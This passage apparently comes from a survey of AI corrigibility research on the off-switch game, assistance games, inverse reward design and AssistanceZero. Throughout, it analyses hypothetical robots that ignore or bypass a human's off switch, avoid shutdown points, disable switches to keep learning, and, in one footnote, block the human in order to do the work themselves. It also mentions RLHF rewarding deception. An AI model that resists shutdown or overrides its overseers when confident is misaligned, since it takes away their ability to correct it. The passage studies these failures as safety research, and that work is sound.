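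The robot's refusal in the game was also easy to justify, because it was helping someone in danger and came back within half a minute. But the robot Milli and colleagues describe would have to tell its owner that she had probably given the wrong order and that it had already done something else.

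## 2017–2025: Deference with a wrong model or after learning ends

A robot that overrules its owner is helpful only if the owner is the one who is mistaken. Carey, whose research MIRI supported, pointed out that people need an off switch for when every other safeguard has failed, such as when a machine is already ignoring its operators. By then, R's beliefs about what H wants may be part of the problem.

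### A plus sign in place of a minus

Carey's main example is a small supervision POMDP in which the programmers may have given R the wrong reward function. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only H knows which. R chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 10 percent chance that R's program has 2 + 52θ instead, and R doesn't know this error is possible.

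| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, by the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

If θ is 1, H orders the safe action. A working R infers θ from the order and obeys. A faulty R calculates that the risky action is better for H regardless of θ, so it treats her order as a mistake and takes the risky action.

This happens 5 percent of the time, and H loses 50 when it does, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gets at most 2 when θ is 0, and at most 1 when θ is 1 and R works properly. Together, these two cases add at most 1.45 to her average, so it is at most −1.05 whatever orders she gives.

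Suppose H has an off switch. After R has started on the risky action, but before it does any harm, she can order it to shut down for a payoff of 0. The switch doesn't help, because a faulty R expects either 2 or 54 from carrying on, and both are more than 0. R is therefore sure that its plan is good, even though it is unsure about θ. Under Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper, waiting is guaranteed to be strictly better only if R gives some probability to the plan being bad.

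Carey adds that an error in the prior or the discount rate can cause the same failure. For example, an R with the correct reward function would also ignore the switch if its prior ruled out θ = 1. Carey chose the numbers to prove that such failures are possible, so they don't indicate how common the failures would be.

### Wiring the switch past R's judgment

The obvious repair is to program R to shut down whenever H orders it, regardless of its own calculations. H can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working R takes the safe action, worth 1, while a faulty R starts the risky action and then shuts down, worth 0. H's average payoff is 0.9.

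The repair fails if R can avoid the point at which H can order a shutdown. A faulty R has a reason to avoid it, because it knows that H occasionally gives a wrong order, and it would regard any shutdown order as a mistake. H then loses as much as she would without the repair.

Carey also considered rewarding R for shutting down. A large enough reward makes a faulty R accept shutdown, but it also makes a working R shut down, so H gets nothing.

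Utility indifference, the technique that Soares and colleagues had studied, would instead give R exactly the payoff it expected from carrying on. In a simple version, small differences in payoff then decide whether R defers. If avoiding the switch would leave R slightly worse off than leaving it alone, R lets H use it, and her average is again 0.9. If avoiding it would leave R better off, perhaps because R can put the switch's hardware to another use, R avoids it. A version that kept R exactly indifferent at all times would often leave its choice undefined. R could settle ties by doing what H says, but because it would be in a tie whenever shutdown was available, it would always defer, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

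### A guarantee from one small module

Exact reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations. Carey argued that the off-switch theorems would apply only if these approximations were free of bugs and suitable for situations nobody had yet encountered. Otherwise the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Carey wanted a guarantee that depended on much less: a small module that watches for shutdown commands, with code simple enough to verify rigorously. The system around it would have to meet these conditions even if its reward function, prior or list of actions was badly wrong:

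- The module can override R's actions.
- R has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- R has some small incentive to keep it.

Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as a kind of assistance game, but did not do so. However, verifying the module's code can show only that the module works while it is in place. R's incentives to keep or remove it come from the reward function and beliefs that Carey assumes may be broken, a weakness that all the failed repairs share.

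Later researchers looked for ways to make deference depend less on the task reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives deference and access to the switch their own utility functions, separate from the task reward. He proves guarantees that allow for some error in learning these functions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would also allow R to leave some options unranked.

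### Teaching R to doubt its own program

Carey's faulty R fails because it assigns no probability to the sign error. Suppose the programmers give it the same wrong formula but have it assign a 10 percent chance to the sign being wrong. R also expects H to choose at random 1 percent of the time and correctly otherwise. After one order for the safe action, R puts the chance of a sign error at about 92 percent, because H would hardly ever give that order if the formula were right. R then obeys. Carey's example is therefore a strong objection only to an R that is uncertain about θ but not about its formula. However, this solution requires the programmers to anticipate the error, at least in general terms.

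Hadfield-Menell and coauthors developed a more general way to allow for designers' mistakes, called inverse reward design. R treats its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. Hadfield-Menell explained the method to Filan using the example of a robot that looks for pots of gold in a park with dirt paths and grass. Its designer tests it there, and the company then sends it to Hawaii, where it encounters lava. The reward she assigned to lava did not affect the robot's behavior in the park, so the robot has no reason to trust that reward.

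Uncertainty about the reward for lava may not be enough to keep the robot out of it. Given the robot's information, lava could have a high reward or a low one, and these possibilities may average out. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors therefore made the robot plan cautiously, giving special weight to the worst rewards that the designer might have meant.

This method deals with mistakes that testing could not reveal, as long as the robot can recognize lava as something new. It doesn't repair a bug in the robot's reasoning, because Carey's other faulty robot, which mistakes a worse action for a better one, would make the same mistake while reasoning about its designer.

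### When R has nothing more to ask

Yudkowsky and MIRI raised an objection, which they called the problem of fully updated deference, that applies even if the code has no bugs. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and quotes Russell and Yudkowsky answering each other.

In the post's example, R thinks that H wants blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with probability one third. R starts to make blue paperclips and H reaches for the off switch, so R rules out blue. R could now pick one of the other two, with an even chance of being right, or make some of each and get half of what is possible. R therefore does better to let H switch it off if she would get more than half of what is possible on her own. If 1,000 equally likely and incompatible goals remained, the threshold would be only 0.1%. With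 only these options, more uncertainty gives R more reason to defer.

But R could also refuse to shut down, find out whether H wants paperclips or staples, and then make the right thing. This would achieve nearly the best possible outcome, so deferring would be better only if H could do about as well without R as R could do for her, which a very capable R won't expect. R also doesn't have to finish learning before it resists, because if it can foresee that it will learn what it needs, it already has a reason to protect itself.

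Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in the original off-switch paper. In their game, H's decision about the switch is R's only source of information about the objective. They warned that an R with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself whether to act.

### Right and wrong conclusions

If H does want red paperclips, R's resistance does her little harm, since R will make what she wants. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a system that has set up its inference correctly and truly resolved its uncertainty does not need an off switch. Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect rule for learning human preferences would produce a machine that people could safely leave in charge. He called such a machine an aligned "sovereign" rather than a corrigible one, because it still would not let anyone switch it off.

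Suppose instead that H wants a universe with people in it and only a modest supply of stationery. None of R's hypotheses represents this preference. When R asks which color she likes and she answers "red", it has learned all it expects to learn. If H then tries to stop R, it can't infer the true reason, because it doesn't consider that reason possible. In the post's story, R kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

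H would have trouble telling these two robots apart in advance, because both ask sensible questions, become confident, and then resist shutdown. If the off switch works only while a robot is still learning, it doesn't protect her from one that has learned the wrong thing.

### Russell's answers

Russell replied that the off-switch game already covers the extra option. The action R proposes could be "do nothing, keep observing", and R should announce that plan like any other unless R is certain how H will respond. H can object if watching might use scarce resources or block a railway line, and Russell saw no problem with watching that is guaranteed to be harmless.

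He is right that Theorem 1 applies to any action, but here it gives R very little reason to ask. Yudkowsky worries that R will plan to keep watching and then act on what it has learned. If R expects this plan to beat a shutdown under every hypothesis it considers, it is certain that the plan is good. By Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, such an R is indifferent between consulting a perfect H and bypassing her, and it has a reason to bypass an H who might err. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly limits its argument about human override to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in human intervention.

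Russell also thought the paperclip example misrepresented CHAI's proposal, because R could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given it a prior that ruled out everything else. A sensible R would begin with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and narrow it gradually while acting cautiously and asking permission.

A broad prior protects against many errors. Suppose R initially gives the truth a probability of one in a million, and each observation doubles the odds in its favor. After 20 observations the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1. But if the prior gives the truth a probability of zero, no number of observations will raise it. Filan made the same distinction in his interview with Hadfield-Menell, who recommended as broad a set of utility functions as possible for worst-case analysis and said the harder task was to find the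 right features for R to consider.

Yudkowsky answered that R stops asking once it expects the drawbacks of getting more information to outweigh the benefits, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thought any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would leave this average far from what humans value.

Russell also argued that R's final estimate doesn't have to be exactly right. If R maximizes a slightly different utility function that still gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they will probably be much better off than without R. This is true when the outcome is nearly right, but a nearly right list of human preferences doesn't guarantee a nearly right outcome. An R that knows 999 of the 1,000 things H cares about may sacrifice the last one completely for small gains in the others. Hadfield-Menell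 told Filan about his theoretical work on this problem, which found that missing features can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

The blog post concludes that Russell's argument works unless R can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's works. That seems a fair summary of the dispute about outcomes. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether uncertainty about the objective keeps a machine permanently willing to be switched off, because even a successful R eventually stops needing to ask.

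### Preferences that keep changing

When Filan suggested that a robot would eventually learn all it could from human behavior, Hadfield-Menell answered that this need not happen if people's preferences drift. Suppose R was certain last month that an action was worth 10 to H, but now sees a 2 percent chance that she has changed her mind and the action is worth −20 to her. The expected value is 9.4 if R acts and 9.8 if it waits for an H who never makes mistakes, so R has a reason to ask again.

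Drift gives R only a weak reason to ask H. In this example, R asks only if H gives the wrong answer less than about 4 percent of the time. Drift also helps only with changes that R can represent. If R considers only paperclips and staples, it will keep checking which of the two H wants, but not whether H wants something else.

Hadfield-Menell responded more broadly that it is probably a mistake to build systems that approach fully rational behavior as they learn. He expected managing goals to become as important a part of AI as achieving them. He thus accepted much of the objection, because safety would then depend on some limit on how R pursues its objective, and the off-switch game doesn't specify one.

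### Does R want to know?

The off-switch argument also relies on R valuing information. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, Neth (2025) points out that I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free evidence assumes a decision maker who maximizes expected utility and is certain to update her beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Neth doubts that an advanced machine would meet either condition.

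An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also refuse it. People might want such machines, since many people are cautious in the same way. Such designs are also plausible for CHAI, because the cautious planning in inverse reward design already departs from maximizing expected utility.

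Calculating the correct posterior is in general too hard for any real computer, and even approximating it can be too hard. A machine with an accurate model of its own limits should also expect that it might sometimes update incorrectly. Neth argues that if R assigns any chance to such an error, however small, there is some situation in which R does best by not learning.

These points weaken the original game's argument less than Neth suggests. If H never errs and her decision is final, waiting can't turn out worse than acting or switching off, so even a very cautious R has no reason to avoid it. R's own updating doesn't matter, because H makes the decision.

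The objection is stronger when R listens to H and then decides for itself, as in the supervision POMDP. An R that might draw the wrong conclusion from a correct answer is then in the same position as one that faces an unreliable H. If it is already very confident, it may refuse to listen even if it expects to misread her only rarely.

### One misleading answer in eighty

Neth also objects that R may not learn H's real preferences even when it asks. The connection might garble her answer, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. R can't sensibly ignore these possibilities, because it needs an accurate model of people for other tasks.

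Neth adapts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which R is deciding whether to book H an expensive hotel. R thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If H always answers truthfully, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If a fraction ε (epsilon) of her answers are misleading, asking is worth:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

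R therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 percent, or roughly one answer in eighty.

Even at 2 percent, R would lose nothing by hearing H's answer if it could then choose freely, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. After a refusal, R believes there is an 84 percent chance that she really doesn't want the hotel. It still expects a benefit of about 2.8 from booking, because she loses only 5 on average from a hotel she dislikes and gains 45 from one she likes. Neth concludes that wanting to learn from H is different from being willing to defer to her.

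Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that R may bypass an H who makes mistakes, so the example doesn't refute their theorems. The error rate at which R stops asking depends heavily on the details. In Russell's version, where the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, R would stop asking if more than about 31 percent of the answers were misleading. Neth assumes that H is as likely to mislead R about a hotel she loves as about one she barely likes. If she is noisily rational instead, most of her errors concern hotels she hardly cares about, and R in Neth's version would ask until about 8 percent of all her answers were wrong. But whatever the pattern of her errors, R will stop asking a fallible H if it becomes confident enough.

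The more important part of Neth's argument is about where that confidence comes from. The off-switch game was attractive because engineers can't reliably write down what people want. If H can mislead R, R's willingness to defer depends on its prior over her preferences, and Neth presumes that this prior is just as hard to write down. That may overstate the difficulty when R has time to learn, since R can start with a quite inaccurate prior and still learn the truth. Yudkowsky himself thought that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be simpler than a full description of them. But R has no time to correct a bad prior when it makes only a single decision.

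Neth grants that R might fail to defer only very rarely, but answers that one failure could be enough to matter if R did something irreversible. The example, again from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. But high stakes can also make R more willing to ask, as the earlier calculations showed. R would change the sky without asking only if its prior made the loss seem too small or too unlikely to justify asking, so this case also depends on R having the right prior.

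### The assumption that data can't replace

A prior broad enough to include every possibility is a safer remedy for these problems when it covers H's preferences than when it covers her mistakes. To learn from H, R must already assume something about how her behavior relates to what she wants. Suppose R thinks H is equally likely to judge its actions correctly 90 percent of the time or only 10 percent of the time. On average, R expects her to be right half the time, so it learns nothing about the action from her use of the switch and has no reason to wait for her.

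Hadfield-Menell told Filan that observation alone can't supply this assumption. Suppose a pattern of activity in someone's brain reliably predicts what she will do next. The pattern might be her looking forward to ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't control. A robot could learn to predict her perfectly without being able to tell which, unless it had other information about what counts as good for her.

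This gives CHAI's defenders a fair reply to demands for a guarantee without assumptions, because every method of learning what people want needs at least one assumption. Even Carey granted that some part of a system must work for its shutdown button to work. The disagreement is over how much has to be right. Neth describes a dilemma in which strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not describe real machines, while weak assumptions describe more machines but prove little. Neth asked CHAI's side for an argument that real systems would very probably meet the strong assumptions.

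The objections show that a machine's uncertainty about H's preferences can't guarantee that it will be safe to switch off if its designers make mistakes. But uncertainty may still give R a reason to defer that it would lack if it were certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this claim with a model in which H sends R information about her preferences. When H is boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for R to leave its switch working.

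Even the modest claim is hard to apply to current technology. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to give a modern AI system a goal such as "find out what this person wants and do it", because developers train these systems by rewarding behavior rather than by writing in a goal. Russell answered that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. Hadfield-Menell had been more cautious in 2021, when he told Filan that using existing technology to design a system as the solution to an assistance game "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own", because the available methods could not track uncertainty well enough in a machine capable enough to be dangerous.

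## 2017–2025: From one game to a general program

In the off-switch game, R waits because H's choice is evidence about what she wants. The argument does not require a switch, because almost anything else a person does can also be evidence, including a demonstration, a correction or the reward function she writes into a robot's program. From 2017 the Berkeley group extended the argument to these other kinds of evidence, and by 2019 Russell was recommending it as a basis for AI in general. To build machines on this basis, researchers also had to solve assistance games much larger than the early examples.

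### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer can't foresee every situation, but that the reward function she writes usually produces good behavior where she tested it. They model the probability that she writes a particular function as proportional to exp(β × *V*), where *V* is the average true reward a robot following that function would earn in the test environment, and β is how good a designer the robot takes her to be.

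As an invented example, suppose she tests the robot in a park where a shortcut crosses three squares of grass. If she writes a penalty for grass, the robot keeps to the path; otherwise it takes the shortcut. A designer who dislikes grass values the shortcut at 3 less than the path, while one who doesn't care about grass values it at 1 more because it saves time. With β = 1, the first writes the penalty 95 percent of the time and the second 27 percent. If R initially considers the two equally likely, finding the penalty in its program raises the probability that she dislikes grass from 50 to 78 percent.

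By the same calculation, R learns nothing from the absence of a penalty for lava. The park has no lava, so a designer who fears it is no more likely to write a penalty for it than a designer who doesn't.

In the off-switch game, R's doubt about the value of its action is an assumption. Here, the doubt comes from the limits of the designer's tests. R can be fairly confident about anything those tests would have revealed, but it stays unsure about the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

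The exact calculation is impractical because R would have to consider every function the designer might have written and work out how a robot would behave under each. One approximation uses a random sample of functions. In another, R treats the behavior her function produces in the test environment as if the designer had demonstrated it, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better R thinks she is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

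### Lava that the designer never saw

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid. Its designer wanted it to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but the test maps were 5 percent lava. The experiment measured how often the robot entered the lava when it took its written reward literally and when it treated that reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

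In the easier versions, the robot's sensors could identify the terrain types. One version introduced lava as a new type. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one read the new squares as grass and the other read them as the target. A literal robot might head for these squares if its written reward relied on the second sensor. A robot using inverse reward design couldn't tell from the training map which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

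In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which was a specific reading for lava. Their typical values depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. She either fitted a reward formula directly to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, or trained a classifier to label each square and assigned a reward to each label.

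Treating the reward as evidence kept the robot out of the lava more reliably than taking the reward literally. With the formula, this approach worked about as well as in the easier versions. Both approaches did worse with the classifier, which had to label every lava square as dirt, grass or target. By the time the robot reasoned about the reward, the label had hidden much of the evidence that the square was unfamiliar.

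These results also depend on cautious planning. The robot sampled possible rewards and chose the route with the best worst case. It did much better when it considered the worst reward separately at each step than when it used one worst reward for the whole route.

The result of worst-case planning depends on which behavior is assigned a reward of zero. If one action scores exactly zero under every possible reward, a cautious robot will choose it over any alternative that might score below zero, however good that alternative is likely to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for zero. When they used the starting square, a very unsure robot tended to stay where it was. This is the closest the experiment comes to a robot switching itself off, though the robot stops without being asked and without consulting anyone. The reference point that worked best was the robot's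 typical behavior in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

A cautious robot will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to fixing this would be asking the designer further questions. Doing so would restore the human decision that the off-switch game depends on. They also acknowledged that the robot's prior must include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its color values, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what the designer wanted. This is the same problem as the missing pharmacy in the commuting example.

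Later versions of the method eased some of these demands. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. It reports that this made the designer's work easier and improved the robot's performance. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the true reward doesn't have to be one of the functions the designer can choose from, so R can consider reward functions that she has no way to write down.

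### Russell's three principles

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell turned this approach into a general proposal for designing AI. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the book's three principles, which come to this:

- A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine starts out unsure what those preferences are.
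- What people do is the ultimate source of information about their preferences.

The proposal predates the book. In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) presented numbered principles and listed "we can just switch it off" among people's reasons for not paying attention to the problem. In workshop slides from the same month, Russell (2017) moved directly from the coffee robot to his proposed remedy, which was not to give the robot an objective at all. He added that a human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes, which corresponds to the perfectly rational H of Theorem 1.

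The book illustrates the argument with the hotel booking that Neth later adapted. In Russell's version, the hotel is equally likely to be worth any amount between −40 and 60 to H. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If R asks first, H accepts 60 percent of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

The off-switch theorem relies on the same three principles: R shares H's payoff, doesn't know whether its action is good for her, and can learn this from her choice. The game therefore shows, in a simple case, that the principles can work together.

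Russell claims much more for machines' uncertainty and deference to people than the game can prove. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that machines' uncertainty, and their need to look to people for guidance, will keep AI systems safe. Russell calls uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial machines "of arbitrary intelligence". The theorem applies to an R of any intelligence, since it contains no measure of intelligence, but it requires H to know whether R's plan is good for her. That will be harder when R's plans are too complicated for her to follow.

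Quanta Magazine compares the principles with the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 fiction, while *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* describes them as a guide for researchers and developers rather than rules to write into a machine. Hadfield-Menell similarly presented assistance games to Filan partly as a way to analyze how people specify goals. He said that training a system on labeled examples is one language for specifying goals, and that it works well for labeling images.

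### Several people, one robot

The idea of "human preferences" is more complicated when a robot serves several people with different wishes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Berkeley group, studies this case with a robot that tries to maximize the sum of the people's payoffs.

The difficulty is that people may gain by misleading the robot. Suppose Ann and Bob rate three drinks from 0 to 10, and the robot makes whichever has the highest total:

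| | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's true rating | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob's true rating | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 10 |

If both are honest, the robot makes tea. If Ann claims that tea is worth 0 to her, tea's total falls to 9 and she gets coffee. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that any rule that doesn't involve chance and has at least three possible outcomes will sometimes reward dishonesty, unless one person dictates the result.

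Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by having people do some of the work themselves before the robot helps. Doing this work earns people something and also demonstrates their preferences. To fake a dislike of tea, Ann would have to pass up tea that she enjoys. If the robot's method of inferring preferences is sufficiently "collegial", in the paper's term, each person does best to be honest whatever the others do. The off-switch game has only one human, so it doesn't determine whose order the robot should follow when one person wants to stop it and another wants it to continue.

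### Learning while helping

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a simpler plan that people had considered, which was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize it. Because this naive plan would separate learning from acting, the AI would again have a fixed goal once training began.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020), whose ten authors include Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, compares this kind of plan with assistance, in which R learns the goal and acts on it within a single problem. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which builds on the same idea, describes one benefit of assistance. An assistant that learns while it helps can focus on the uncertainties that affect its decisions. For example, if there is only white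 bread in the house, R has no reason to find out whether H prefers brown.

R can also start work before it knows the whole goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a cooking game. H wants either a sandwich, made from one unit of meat and two of bread, or a soup, made from one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes, but she can't tell R which. At each step, each player adds one unit of any ingredient or does nothing, and they score only if they complete the right recipe.

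R first adds meat, which both recipes need, while watching what H does. Suppose she acts as though she were alone. If she wants soup, she is equally likely to start with meat, bread or tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she is equally likely to start with meat or bread. When she adds bread, the probability that she wants a sandwich rises only from 50 to 60 percent. If she knows that R is learning from her, she instead adds tomatoes when she wants soup and waits when she wants a sandwich. R can then infer from either move exactly what to make, and it has already done part of the work.

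Across several versions of this game, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while a pair using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. As in the earlier kitchen experiments, much of this gain came from H's teaching. With three ingredients and four recipes, the players succeeded more than 90 percent of the time if H taught. If she didn't, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time when she was rational and about 40 percent when she was noisy.

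Shah and colleagues also established a simplification that proved useful later. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues describe it in *AssistanceZero* (2025), once H's policy is fixed, finding R's best reply is an ordinary POMDP with one decision maker. H becomes part of the environment, and her actions depend on a goal that R can't see. This loses some of the original idea, because H doesn't adapt her policy to R.

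### Why exact solutions grow out of reach

In the 2016 method of solving an assistance game, the imaginary coordinator can choose from |*A*<sub>H</sub>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> × |*A*<sub>R</sub>| joint instructions, where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Each new possible goal multiplies this total by the number of actions H has. Exact methods for POMDPs take time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so even a small kitchen soon becomes too large for them to solve.

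Malik and colleagues found that nearly all of these rules are unnecessary. Planning for a POMDP works backward from the final step, using a Bellman update to calculate the value of each plan from the values of what follows it. By the time the planner evaluates a move for R, it already has a plan for how R will respond to anything H might do. Because H knows θ, the planner can then calculate where each of her actions would lead for each θ and keep only the best, instead of trying every rule she might follow.

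The planner then has to choose only among R's own actions, and the modified update is provably still optimal. In the cooking game with two ingredients, each player has three possible actions. This is how long the two methods took:

| Possible recipes | Rules H could follow | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
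| 4 | 81 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modification also improved approximate methods, which simulate a sample of possible games instead of working through them all. With four ingredients and four recipes, for example, one such method scored 0.63 on average with the modification and 0.43 without it.

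The modified update also works when H isn't perfectly rational. She can follow any rule that sets the probability of each of her actions based on how good those actions are, including the noisily rational one, as long as R knows the rule.

Malik and colleagues solved one game with about ten billion states, but they considered their work far from real-world complexity. Their method removed the list of rules for H but still had to calculate a separate value for every possible θ, which is easy for six recipes but impossible when the goal is something like the design of a house.

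### A house in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues took on that larger problem. Their eight-member team included Russell and Dragan, and Open Philanthropy's funding for CHAI helped pay for the work. They made a game based on Minecraft, in which players build things from blocks. Only H can see the plan of a house. Either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and R has to work out how to help by watching what H does.

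The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment because the position is out of reach or the action makes no sense. Each correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1. People built the houses in an earlier study, and the tests use houses that R did not train on.

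There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20. R can still make good guesses because the houses have a lot in common. It needs to know very little about a particular house to help dig the foundation, but much more to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that improves a policy by trial and error. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but when the plan was hidden, the basic version gave H no help. Most of R's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so R learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward also depended on H's actions, which made it hard for R to tell whether its own had helped.

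Performance improved slightly when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded R only for its own blocks and gave it extra credit for choosing the right kind. But this changed the problem R was solving. They warn in a footnote that an assistant rewarded this way might gain by preventing the human from acting, so that it could do the work itself. A training shortcut can therefore bring back the kind of incentive that the shared reward was meant to remove.

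### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn both what H wanted and what to do about it from the same noisy reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Whereas AlphaZero is given the rules for winning and the effect of each move, R is given neither the reward nor H's next action, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

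1. A neural network with a memory reads the history of the game so far. It gives four outputs: a probability for each action R might take, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the finished house and a prediction of H's next action.
2. R searches ahead from the current position. In each simulated step, it picks an action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried, then draws a response for H from the network's predictions.
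3. The search estimates the reward for that step by averaging over the predicted houses. When it reaches a situation that it hasn't considered before, it asks the network how good the situation is and uses the answer to update the value of the moves that led there.
4. After 100 such simulations, R usually takes the action that the search chose most often.
5. Training runs 256 games in parallel and stores 64 steps from each. It then adjusts the network so that its suggested actions come closer to the search's choices, and its three predictions come closer to the reward, house and human actions that really occurred. An extra penalty stops the network from changing its predictions about houses too abruptly, since it otherwise tends to fit the latest ones too closely.
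6. The process repeats 500 times, for a total of about 8 million steps.

The network avoids listing 10<sup>400</sup> houses by predicting each position separately, so 1,100 positions with ten possibilities each require only 11,000 probabilities. This loses information about how the blocks are related. If R has narrowed a house down to all stone or all wood, separate predictions can't record that the blocks will match. The loss probably matters little in this game, because R scores each block on its own and makes new predictions after every action.

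Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated H that imitated human players, using 1,000 games for each of the main results:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks H placed or broke | House built by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

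AssistanceZero did just as well in the test when it used the network's output directly, without searching. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from what it learned in training, not from extra computation during the game.

### A model of the builder

R's help depends on how well it predicts H, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. Their data came from 18 games played by five people, who built alone in half of them and with an expert human helper in the other half. The table compares three of the models with real players. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to the actions people actually took.

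| Builder | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation of human play | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |

The noisily rational model described the players very poorly. It initially built three times as fast as they did, and it predicted their actions less accurately than any other model. Assistants trained with it or with the other purely reward-seeking model also performed worst overall when paired with different builders. These results are a serious warning about off-switch calculations that assume a noisily rational H. However, building a house takes far more steps than deciding whether to press a switch, so the model has more chances to be wrong.

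Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The combined model looks ahead for actions that earn reward but favors those a person would likely take. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the assistant for their remaining experiments.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Developers usually train a chatbot on large amounts of text, then train it to imitate good answers, and finally train it to produce answers that human raters prefer, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can reward deception, because raters can be fooled, and that it discourages clarifying questions, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. In an assistance game, R gains nothing by merely appearing to help.

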